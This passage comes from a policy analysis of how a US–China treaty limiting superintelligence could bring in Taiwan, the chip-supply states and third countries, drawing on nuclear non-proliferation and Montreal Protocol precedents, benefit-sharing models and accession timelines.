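If the chip-making countries joined only after the United States and China had signed, there would be a gap in the count of chips. The Dutch export rules, for example, took effect almost eleven months after the American controls of October 2022. At its recent rate of growth, the world's stock of AI computing power would nearly triple in that time. A signed treaty would slow that growth by reducing demand for chips, but inspectors would still begin with a very large number of chips that no neutral record covered. The United States and China would also have announced a limit they could not verify, so they would urgently need Taiwan and South Korea, which could demand more in return for joining. The United States could respond by threatening to use its export law, and China by threatening to restrict trade. Companies under such pressure may hand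 over records, but they would probably take little care to make them accurate.

Signing at the same time avoids most of this. But if the treaty named the states that had to ratify it, any of them could keep it out of force, as India can with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI treaty could instead take effect once its parties accounted for, say, 90% of the world's production of advanced AI chips. It still couldn't reach that threshold without Taiwan, because Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of these chips.

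The other three have less power to block a count than their market shares suggest. One complete set of factory records gives an upper limit on the number of chips, and a second set can be used to check the first. Inspectors with Taiwanese and Korean records could manage without Dutch ones, though they would know less about China's factories. The Netherlands matters more for denying chips to a holdout, because it could undermine the whole effort by selling that country EUV machines. The Dutch would therefore have the most bargaining power when the talks turned to enforcement. They would probably also want the European Union to take part, much as Euratom's members insisted on negotiating their nuclear inspections as a group.

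For a strict limit, it looks best for the chip-making countries to sign at the same time as the United States and China, with technical work on records starting earlier. This would change only part of the bilateral-first plan. The United States and China could still settle the limit on training between themselves, but they would need the countries whose factories would keep the records to help settle how to verify it.

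### How Taiwan could take part

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not sign a treaty that Taiwan also signed as an equal state. Most governments, including the American one, do not recognise Taiwan as a state. If the treaty did not mention Taiwan, Beijing could argue that China's signature covered the island, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty normally binds a party across all its territory. It might then claim the right to send Chinese officials into TSMC's factories, which no Taiwanese government would accept.

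The World Trade Organization (WTO) admitted Taiwan without recognising it as a state. Its founding agreement is open to states and to any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy in its external trade. Hong Kong is a member on the same basis, so the category does not imply statehood. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. An AI treaty could use the same clause. A customs territory controls its export licences, production figures and shipping records, so Taiwan could accept duties covering them in its own name. A vote on military action against a non-member would be much harder to fit into this category.

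Fisheries offer a second model. Taiwan takes part in the commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific as a "fishing entity", after signing a separate instrument agreeing to be bound by the convention. China is a full member.

The closest precedent for inspecting chip factories in Taiwan is the IAEA's monitoring of nuclear material there. The IAEA stopped recognising the government in Taipei in December 1971, but it still checks the material under an agreement it made with Taipei and Washington that year. International inspectors could enter TSMC's factories on similar terms, with no Chinese or American officials among them. The MIRI draft relies on Chinese and American inspectors, so it would need an exception to allow this.

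Taiwan already makes commitments to the United States without a treaty. In January 2026, the two sides' unofficial missions, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, signed a memorandum in which Taiwan promised to help build industrial parks, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Later that month, Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a joint statement but did not sign the declaration. *Lai* (Lin, 2026) reports that Helberg had left open the possibility of Taiwan signing later if the two sides could agree on the text. 何 reported that Taiwan attended a Pax Silica summit in June as a non-signatory.

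These bilateral arrangements are quick, but they would be a poor basis for counting chips. Taiwan's records would reach China through Washington, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a chip partnership between the United States and Taiwan that is growing steadily closer. Beijing would trust the figures more if they went straight from the factories to an international agency.

Taiwan would have more reason than any other supply-chain state to demand concessions before joining. AI chips brought in nearly a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their factories helps deter a Chinese attack. A treaty that cut demand for the chips would reduce that revenue and weaken any such deterrent. Taiwan would probably ask for a firmer American commitment to its defence, the concession China would be least willing to accept. China might ask Washington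 to oppose Taiwanese independence in exchange for accepting any limit on AI.

The legal form of an arrangement would also affect how long it lasted. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, on an invitation that had to be renewed each year. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Taiwan has kept its seat at the WTO because membership there does not depend on a yearly invitation.

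## What third countries could be offered in return for joining

Taiwan and the Netherlands can set conditions for joining because the two powers need their factories and machines. Most third countries have nothing comparable to withhold. They would be giving up the right to build the most advanced AI and would want something in return. Scher and colleagues say little about what they could be offered, beyond mentioning security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

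*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a fuller bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep AI chips from countries that stayed out. The sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead and leaves open whether China could join, so the plan doesn't start with a US–China agreement. But a US–China treaty could offer other countries much the same exchange.

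### What there is to share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and money. They also count a share in decisions as a benefit. Third countries could also be offered security guarantees, which non-nuclear states wanted from the NPT.

| Benefit | Examples | What a state keeps if it leaves the treaty |
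|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Subsidised use over the internet; models adapted to local languages | Nothing, unless it holds the weights |
| Computing power | Time in shared data centres; chips | The chips, but not the rented time |
| Money | Payments from a global fund; dividends from shares in AI companies | Whatever it has already received |
| Security | A promise not to use AI against members; help against cyberattacks | Defences already in place |
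| A vote | A seat on the council, or on a board that manages the benefits | Nothing |

Countries would value these benefits very differently. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so a subscription to a leading model would do little for them. In early 2025, moderate use of such a model through its developer's API cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues put that at 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Money is the most flexible benefit. Shares in AI companies would also work as insurance, because they would probably pay most if AI displaced many workers.

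France can afford AI subscriptions and would want something to replace Mistral's future models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to help partners obtain useful AI applications, partly so that they seek less frontier computing power of their own. That might satisfy a government that wants higher productivity, but not one that wants to stop depending on Washington.

The treaty's greatest benefit cannot serve as a reward for joining, because a halt that prevents a catastrophe, or prevents one country from dominating the rest, would protect holdouts as much as members. A government could therefore welcome the treaty and still refuse to join. To persuade it, the US and China would need to offer something that only members receive.

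### When a state would accept

A simple model of the decision has a state joining if

$$A + S > qG,$$

where *A* is the value of the benefits it gets only by joining, *S* the cost of the penalties it avoids, *q* its chance of building superintelligence successfully on its own, and *G* its gain if it does. The benefits may come late or not at all. If the government thinks they will arrive with probability *p*, after *t* years, and discounts the future at a yearly rate *d*, the condition becomes

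$$\frac{pA}{(1+d)^t} + S > qG.$$

The numbers below are invented and describe a middle power with *A* = 40, *S* = 30, *q* = 5% and *G* = 1,000, using a discount rate of 10%. Dollar amounts are present values in billions.

| Case | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government fully trusts the promise, and the benefits come at once | 70 | 50 | Joins |
| It thinks the promise has an even chance | 50 | 50 | Could go either way |
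| An even chance, and the benefits come after five years | 42 | 50 | Stays out |
| Full trust, but its chance of success alone is 10% | 70 | 100 | Stays out |
| An even chance and a five-year wait, but it sees a 10% risk that "success" ends in a disaster costing 5,000 | 42 | 20 | Joins |

In this example, a slow and doubtful promise loses more than two-thirds of its value, while the penalties keep their full value. If the treaty's founders cannot make their promises believable, they would have to rely more on threats. Governments have reason to doubt promises to share wealth. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that a non-profit would receive the rest, but later dropped the cap.

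More capable countries also have to be offered more to join. Aid for poor countries may be fair and may make the treaty more legitimate, but it would do little to persuade the next country capable of developing superintelligence to join.

A government's fear of the technology affects its decision to join more than any plausible offer does. In the last row, the government would join even if it expected no benefits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a similar choice for two rivals, and finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could do better by joining, given plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of doom. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next. It also assumes that signatories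 fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If third countries were that afraid, they would need to be offered fairly little to join.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources it brings to a 20% chance of all of them. After the race, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

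The same reasoning could apply to smaller countries, and the guaranteed share might not have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a share *s* of the total at √*s*, so each further gain matters less. It would then prefer a guaranteed share *s* to a chance *q* of getting everything whenever *s* > *q*², so a country with a 5% chance would accept any share above 0.25%. The last stage of MIRI's scenario is to build superintelligence under controls, so a share in the results may be the most valuable thing the founders could promise. It would also be one of the hardest promises to believe, because the founders might not have to keep it for decades.

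### What Article IV delivered

Mexico and Nigeria helped to strengthen Article IV of the NPT, under which countries that gave up the bomb were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Much of this help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and fellowships. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the programme had €135 million in 2024, up from €79 million in 2015. It serves about 150 countries and territories, an average of less than €1 million each. Dennis and colleagues put the estimated computing cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, more than half the programme's total for 2024.

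The programme depends on a few large donors. GAO (1997), the audit office of the US Congress, found that 72 of the IAEA's 124 members paid nothing into the technical cooperation fund in 1996. In 2024, 50 of 177 members paid nothing, though the fund still collected 95% of its target.

Recipients nonetheless value the programme. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* reports that most developing countries considered it as important as inspections, while the main donors put inspections first. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* argues that combining the two was pivotal to the IAEA's acceptance. Some of the work has obvious uses and little military value. In 2016, for example, the United States gave nearly $4 million for research on sterilising the mosquitoes that carry Zika, according to a speech published by New Paradigms Forum. But O'Keefe notes that some in the Global South feel such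 programmes have fallen short of their aspirations.

Technical cooperation had a more basic defect as a reward for joining the NPT, because countries could get it without joining. India, Israel and Pakistan received assistance as members of the IAEA, and GAO (2009) found that neither the agency nor the United States had tried to exclude them.

### India's exemption in 2008

Access to the nuclear market was a better reward because exporters actually withheld it. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, agreed that a non-nuclear-weapon state could buy reactors and fuel from its members only if it accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. The NPT's parties endorsed the same condition in 1995, when they made the treaty permanent. The rule barred sales to India because the NPT does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

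On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its restrictions on nuclear exports at the urging of the United States. The group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but they gave way. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. It also repeated its commitment to a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

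Supporters of the exemption had a case, since India was not going to disarm, had a good record of not passing on its technology, and was putting more of its reactors under inspection. But countries that had given up the bomb in exchange for nuclear trade now saw India keep its weapons and get the trade as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* (2010) reports that cooperation with India had raised questions about the benefits of the regime. Non-aligned governments protested, and Pakistan demanded the same treatment. China later built more reactors in Pakistan without an exemption from the group.

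No country left the NPT over the exemption, so its direct damage was limited. It may have done more harm by showing future holdouts that a country with a large enough market might get a treaty's benefits by waiting. In the model, *A* and *S* both fall when a government expects a later exemption, because it no longer expects to lose much by staying out. American and Chinese companies would want to sell AI to a large holdout, and either country's government might want it as a friend. Requiring both governments to approve any exemption would help, but not if both wanted to grant one.

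### The fund that helped bring in every country

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the more encouraging precedent. China and India stayed out of the protocol at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

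The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such goods, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The effects of the money and the trade measures are hard to separate, but each made the other more useful, because a country could get help only as a party and could not buy what it needed from parties if it stayed out.

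The fund's design also gave recipients some protection. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. In the 1990 amendment, the parties also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A country that does not receive them can notify the other parties, who then suspend the usual non-compliance procedure while they consider its case.

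Donors agreed to contribute $965 million to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund for 2024 to 2026, more than twice as much a year as the IAEA has for technical cooperation. They could work out how much to pay because engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. There is no similar way to calculate what France would lose if Mistral stopped training larger models.

Payment did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to end production. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. A superintelligence treaty might fail if a violation went unnoticed for six years.

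Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to combine rewards and trade measures for AI. An international body would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The MIRI draft already restricts trade by banning chip sales to non-members, but it has no fund. A fund with an evenly divided board could give other countries a real vote over benefits without weakening the founders' veto over training limits and inspections.

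### What China and the G7 offer now

The United States and China already compete to supply AI to third countries. On 17 June 2026 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, invited every country to join the organisation that became the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). China also promises developing countries help with technology and training, and its companies publish models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

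At the G7 summit in France that same week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules. The Next Web complains that nobody had consulted the Global South on the idea. Tanner and colleagues report that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the summit's discussions, though those countries may not have been consulted on this particular idea. Later in June, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI growth.

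China's offer is broader, but the American offer covers better models. Neither requires a country to limit its own AI, so neither is yet the kind of bargain O'Keefe describes. Both governments want influence in return, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry between the US and China significantly affects how AI's benefits spread. Kenya or Brazil can currently use one supplier's offer to seek better terms from the other, and would lose that advantage if the two suppliers agreed on common terms.

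Free models also weaken any joint offer. A government that can download a good model without signing anything will concede little in return for access. The founders could make access more valuable by ending the publication of weights, which a strict treaty might require anyway. But Dennis and colleagues warn of almost exactly this tactic, in which powerful states restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread and then offer to relax the restriction as a favour. Third countries would probably see it that way even if the founders' motive was safety.

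### Whether sharing would spread dangerous AI

A treaty against superintelligence could defeat its own purpose if it gave members the means to build it. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI could help people misuse it, for example to develop biological weapons, and could add competitors who cut corners on safety. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

The nuclear evidence is mixed. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the vast majority of the IAEA's projects transferred no sensitive material or technology, though some went to countries of concern. The agency had earmarked about $1.3 million to help Iran finish its Bushehr power plant, over American objections. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined projects since 1972 and found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium, were more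 likely to seek weapons. Part of the correlation may arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for such help.

Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) attributes much of the low rate of proliferation to governments that feared it and intervened to prevent it. Both can be right if the kind of help and its supervision matter more than the amount of help.

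For AI, the closest equivalents of fuel-cycle technology are chips and model weights. O'Keefe's test is whether a state could leave the agreement and keep what it had received. Money and narrow applications, such as a tool for diagnosing crop disease, pass well enough because keeping them would bring a state little closer to superintelligence. Internet access to a model that stays on its owner's computers also passes. The founders could share computing power by renting it out from monitored data centres, where the operator can check whether a customer is training a model or only running one. Hosted access would still need the same limits on AI-assisted research that the founders' own companies would face.

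### Whether the givers could take it back

The benefits that are safest for the founders to give are also the easiest for them to withdraw. A country might run its hospitals and tax offices on an American model, then face a demand to change its foreign policy or lose the service. Dennis and colleagues think such a country could end up more vulnerable than if it had never accepted the offer.

American policy in the past two years makes this fear reasonable. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips and model weights. The new administration planned to repeal the rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and rescinded it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, and the government later reversed that decision too.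 At the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries.

A treaty could make it harder for the United States and China to withdraw the benefits they had promised. They could pay several years' contributions into the fund in advance and place monitored data centres in recipient countries, where a host government could at least keep the machines running during a dispute. Both could also promise to supply every member, so that if one cut off a country, the other would have to replace the service. This safeguard would depend on their rivalry and would fail if they acted together.

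The Montreal Protocol allows a country's duties to be eased when promised help does not arrive. That would be too dangerous here, because a late payment could then allow a country to go ahead with a training run. Founders that failed to deliver could instead forfeit money already in the fund, or lose their votes on how to spend it. Neither penalty would hurt the United States or China much, so a cautious government would probably ask for its benefits early and in a form it could keep.

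## When other countries join an agreement that two states made

The premise about capacity means only that the United States and China can start. The bilateral-first argument also requires them to settle terms faster than many countries could, and then requires other states to join or give way before a third developer catches up. Earlier agreements led by two powers offer a rough test of these requirements. The last row of the table adds the MIRI draft for comparison.

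| Agreement | Did the founders limit themselves? | Could others change the text? | What joiners got | What holdouts faced | Who stayed out | Time to agree on a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | In part; they went on testing underground | No | Nothing extra | Nothing | France, China | Ten days, after almost five years of failed talks |
| NPT | Hardly | Yes, except on who may have the bomb | Civil nuclear help | Loss of nuclear trade, mostly after 1992 | India, Pakistan, Israel; France and China until 1992 | Two and a half years |
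| SALT I | Yes, near existing levels | Closed to others | – | – | – | Two and a half years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, though the Soviet Union cheated | A little | A promise of scientific cooperation | Nothing | Israel; France and China until 1984 | Eight months from joint text to signature |
| INF Treaty | Yes, a complete ban | Closed to others | – | – | – | Six years, with interruptions |
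| Kigali | Yes | Yes | Money and later deadlines | A future ban on trade in HFCs | A minority of countries | Just over three years from Sunnylands |
| Paris | Yes, at levels they chose | Most of it | Targets of their own choosing; climate aid | Nothing | Iran; the United States has left | Thirteen months from the Beijing announcement |
| MIRI draft | Yes, severely | No | Supervised use of chips | Loss of chips, possibly attack | ? | ? |

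None of the seven earlier agreements combines the features of the MIRI draft, in which two founders set limits on something they value and then invite other countries to join. In SALT and the INF Treaty, the founders limited weapons they valued but invited nobody else. When most of the world joined an agreement, either the founders had given up little, as with the NPT, or other countries had helped set the limits, as with the Kigali Amendment. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to an exception, but the United States had already renounced those weapons and the Soviet Union cheated. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and nobody knows who would have joined the INF Treaty if it had been open from the start.

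The evidence only partly supports the premise that two states can reach an agreement faster than many can. Two powers agreed quickly when they left out the hardest question or banned something they barely wanted. But the United States and the Soviet Union took about twice as long to agree on the INF Treaty as nearly 200 countries took to agree on the Kigali Amendment.

France and China stayed out, for at least the first dozen years, of the three arms treaties in the table that were open to other countries. Each had, or was about to have, what the founders wanted to restrict. China would be a founder of a US–China superintelligence agreement, but France, home to the AI company Mistral, would still be an outsider with relevant capability.

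### Starting with the countries that want it

Many international organisations begin with a few members and grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that founders may have good reason to build them this way. The more governments an agreement includes, the less it can usually demand of them. Founders can reduce this trade-off by admitting members one after another, according to how much cooperation each wants.

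Suppose five countries would ideally like to cut a pollutant by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If all five negotiate by consensus, the least willing can limit the agreed cut to 10%. If the two keenest start alone, they can agree on 45% and require their consent for any change. The third country must then choose between a 45% cut and staying out. If it joins, the fourth has only one other country outside with it, and staying out may become more expensive. Downs and colleagues tested their argument on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

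The theory assumes that the founders want the agreement more than anyone else does, so it gives little support to starting with the United States and China. The MIRI draft instead chooses its founders for their chips. Trump opposes global rules on AI, and Xi has accepted no limit on Chinese developers. Two reluctant governments would probably write a weak text, and a rule against reopening it would then prevent countries that join later from strengthening it. The September 2026 commitments, a dialogue and an incident channel, are roughly what the theory predicts.

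If anything, the European Union's example favours the coalition of middle powers that Amadori and co-authors proposed, which would start with willing governments. But the European Union could grow slowly because it could serve its purpose while other countries remained outside. A superintelligence treaty could not serve its purpose without the two leading developers, so it could not wait for them to join later.

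### Rivals as joint enforcers

A theory of the NPT better fits an agreement between two rivals. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that most countries complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, while the superpowers colluded to coerce the few that wanted the bomb regardless. Their theory combines two earlier explanations of the treaty, one as a grand bargain that countries joined because it served them and the other as a cartel that the nuclear powers forced on the rest.

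The superpowers had the means to coerce a few countries but not dozens, so they needed most countries to hold back willingly, and those countries would do so only if someone restrained their neighbours. Julia Macdonald explains in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, that the superpowers also had to act together, so that they shared the burden and neither could exploit the other's restraint.

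The theory predicts that most states would join an AI agreement without much pressure, and that each founder would have to enforce it among its own partners. The United States would have to stop a French or Japanese project, and China would have to stop a Russian one. If either let such a project continue, the other would suspect that its rival had moved its own programme abroad.

It is less certain why the superpowers began to collude. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the trouble caused by allies that had recently acquired nuclear weapons, such as France in NATO and China in the Soviet camp. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the review forum, thinks the Soviet Union's nuclear parity mattered more, because it left both sides vulnerable. He also thinks Moscow mainly feared West Germany. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect quick collusion on AI. No third country's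 AI has yet caused Washington or Beijing comparable trouble, and if they waited for that to happen before starting a pause, it would probably be too late. Nuti's explanation is slightly more hopeful, since the best American and Chinese models are only months apart, but each government would also have to feel vulnerable to the technology itself.

Maddux and Macdonald note that the theory leaves open whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The United States and China now compete to supply third countries. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when nuclear suppliers form a cartel, and that great-power competition makes the cartel harder to sustain. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry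 is now eroding the non-proliferation regime that superpower cooperation once supported.

The superpowers also protected their clients. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), countries could do without nuclear weapons if they were certain that their own superpower would defend them against the other. A country that joined a halt on superintelligence would instead need proof that both founders had stopped, but under the MIRI draft, France would have to rely on the founders' own assurances.

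### One treaty and many side deals

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) asks how founders can bring in other countries at the lowest cost. In his model, two neighbours each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. A country that arms alone pays *c* for them and gains influence worth *z*, while its neighbour loses *z*. If both arm, each pays *c* and neither gains influence. If neither arms, neither gains or loses anything.

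Let *A* again be the benefit of joining and *S* the penalty for staying out. If the neighbour arms, a country does better by joining when

$$A - z \ge -c - S,$$

and if the neighbour joins too, when

$$A \ge z - c - S.$$

Both conditions reduce to

$$A + S \ge z - c.$$

The founders therefore have to offer more, or threaten more, where the rivalry is intense or the weapon is cheap.

A general treaty offers every country the same terms, so it gives some countries more than they need to join. Suppose 80 countries each need an offer worth 1, fifteen need 5 and five need 50. A treaty that satisfied all 100 would have to offer each of them 50, for a total of 5,000. A treaty worth 1 to each member, with separate deals worth another 4 to each of the fifteen, would total 155 and leave five countries out. The founders in Verdier's account take a similar approach. They use the treaty alone for easy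 cases, add security guarantees or threats for harder ones, and exclude and punish countries that demand too much.

The NPT roughly fits this pattern. Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly on the treaty's ordinary terms. The United States had to deal with South Korea individually. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying an American reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. India wanted the nuclear powers to disarm in return for its joining, but disarmament would have undermined the guarantees that kept American allies from building their own bombs.

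In Verdier's formula, a state's condition for joining doesn't depend on what its neighbours do. This doesn't fit one of his own examples, Sweden, whose prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that his country's choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired nuclear weapons. Nor does it fit Pakistan's refusal to sign without India. A French government would probably also look at what Britain and India were doing before it gave up its AI developers.

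For superintelligence, the founders could not save money by leaving out the countries that are most expensive to include. Verdier values each country's restraint equally, but an AI pause depends mostly on the few countries that could catch up. In the example, the founders should pay another 250 for the last five countries and worry less about the 80. Verdier also assumes that everyone knows each country's price. In practice, once France had a special deal, other governments would have a reason to announce ambitious AI programmes and ask for one too. Every country's price also rises the longer the founders wait, because *c* falls as algorithms improve.

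The model treats the founders as a single actor whose promises and threats everyone believes. Verdier's own statistics suggest that this assumption matters. The United States and the Soviet Union lost their near-monopoly on nuclear fuel in 1977, and from then until 1991 countries ratified the NPT at about half the usual rate. Verdier connects the recovery after 1991 with the rebirth of the nuclear cartel. If Washington and Beijing fell out after signing an AI treaty, other countries might similarly stop joining.

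### The two-year clock

Take MIRI's estimate for a joint pause, a couple of years, as 24 months. Suppose a treaty takes *E* months from signature to entry into force, and the most capable third country joins *J* months after that. If the founders stop training when they sign, and the third country needs *T* months to catch up, they succeed only if

$$E + J < T.$$

If the founders stop only when the treaty enters into force, they need *J* < *T*. Waiting gives them more time to persuade others, but it also gives each founder a reason to train as large a model as possible before the deadline.

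| Agreement | Months from signature or adoption to entry into force | When some important latecomers joined, counted from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 2 | France and China: never |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 | Closed to others |
| Paris, 2015 | 11 | Russia: 46 months |
| NPT, 1968 | 20 | West Germany: 82 months; Japan: 95 months; France and China: 24 years |
| Kigali, 2016 | 26 | China: 56 months; India: 59; the United States: 72 |
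| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 35 | France and China: 12 years |

Two determined governments can ratify quickly. At the INF Treaty's pace, the founders would have 18 months left to bring in the third country. They would have four months at the NPT's pace and no time left at the Kigali Amendment's. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so the founders could start inspections during that time.

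The latecomers are a bigger problem. The countries in the table were chosen because they were slow to join, and others were much faster. India and the EU, for instance, joined the Paris Agreement within ten months, but they had chosen their own targets. West Germany had to accept terms that others had written, and it took almost seven years to join even though it relied on the United States for its defence.

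Coercion can bring a country into a treaty faster. In September 2013 the United States was threatening to bomb Syria over a sarin attack. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and within days Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It became a party a month later, but it hid part of its stock and used chemical weapons again. The case shows that rivals can act together against a weak country, but it is a poor guide to what they could do to France or India, which have nuclear weapons.

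### Faster progress and open weights

Faster progress could make the two-year estimate either too long or too short. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. If a third-country developer did the same while the leaders stood still, it would close a 24-month gap in 12 months. If only the leaders doubled their pace for a year before they stopped, the gap would grow to 36 months, because they would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate while the third-country developer made 12.

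Models with published weights make the shorter figure more likely, because a developer in Paris or Bengaluru could start from the best open Chinese model. If that model is six to nine months behind the American frontier, the developer could close the gap in six to nine months at the leaders' old pace, or in three to four and a half months at twice that pace. These are lower limits, because they assume the developer has the chips and staff to improve the model that fast. Few developers outside the two countries do, and a ban on chip sales would keep that number small for a while.

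Chinese open models are already widely used. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. Price explains much of the shift. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

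The United States and China could therefore gain time by ending the release of weights for strong models as soon as serious talks began, months before they signed anything. This would be a sacrifice for China, because open models are a large part of what it offers developing countries.

Negotiations also take time. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, as many AI company leaders expect, though other researchers are more sceptical. A treaty that took as long to negotiate as SALT I and as long to ratify as the INF Treaty would need three years before any third country joined.

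### What governments have said

European officials have asked for both limits on AI and more AI of their own. On 16 September 2026, a week before Xi arrived in Washington, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing AI development, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models, according to García Herrero.

Two months later, at a meeting in Dublin that ended on 13 November, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that von der Leyen announced plans, backed by about €30 billion, for seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). Emmanuel Macron called for faster decisions and more investment. António Costa, the president of the European Council, wanted Europe to reduce its critical dependencies but also stressed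 supervision and international cooperation. None of them was responding directly to the Trump–Xi meetings.

European governments were also wary of joining an American-led group. They objected to Washington's plan to widen Pax Silica because its definitions were vague, it used the term "superintelligence" and it could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A treaty that its founders could amend without European consent would threaten that freedom much more.

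Kazakhstan has joined both American and Chinese AI initiatives. According to *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune, its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The State Department has since said that countries cannot be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision for "super intelligence", by which it meant AI in general. China's embassy in Washington answered that AI "should not be owned by major countries", a principle that would be hard to reconcile with a council made up only of the United States and China.

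### What commentators fear

Commentators have been much blunter about exclusion. The economist Alicia García Herrero places Europe in an "N-2" group of everyone except the United States and China, with no seat when those two discuss AI. She expects them to manage incidents between themselves, each with a group of countries that follow it, while the EU regulates products that Europe doesn't make. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. In The Straits Times, Gideon Rachman called November's meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" and compared it to the 1945 Yalta conference, where the Allied leaders settled much of Europe's future.

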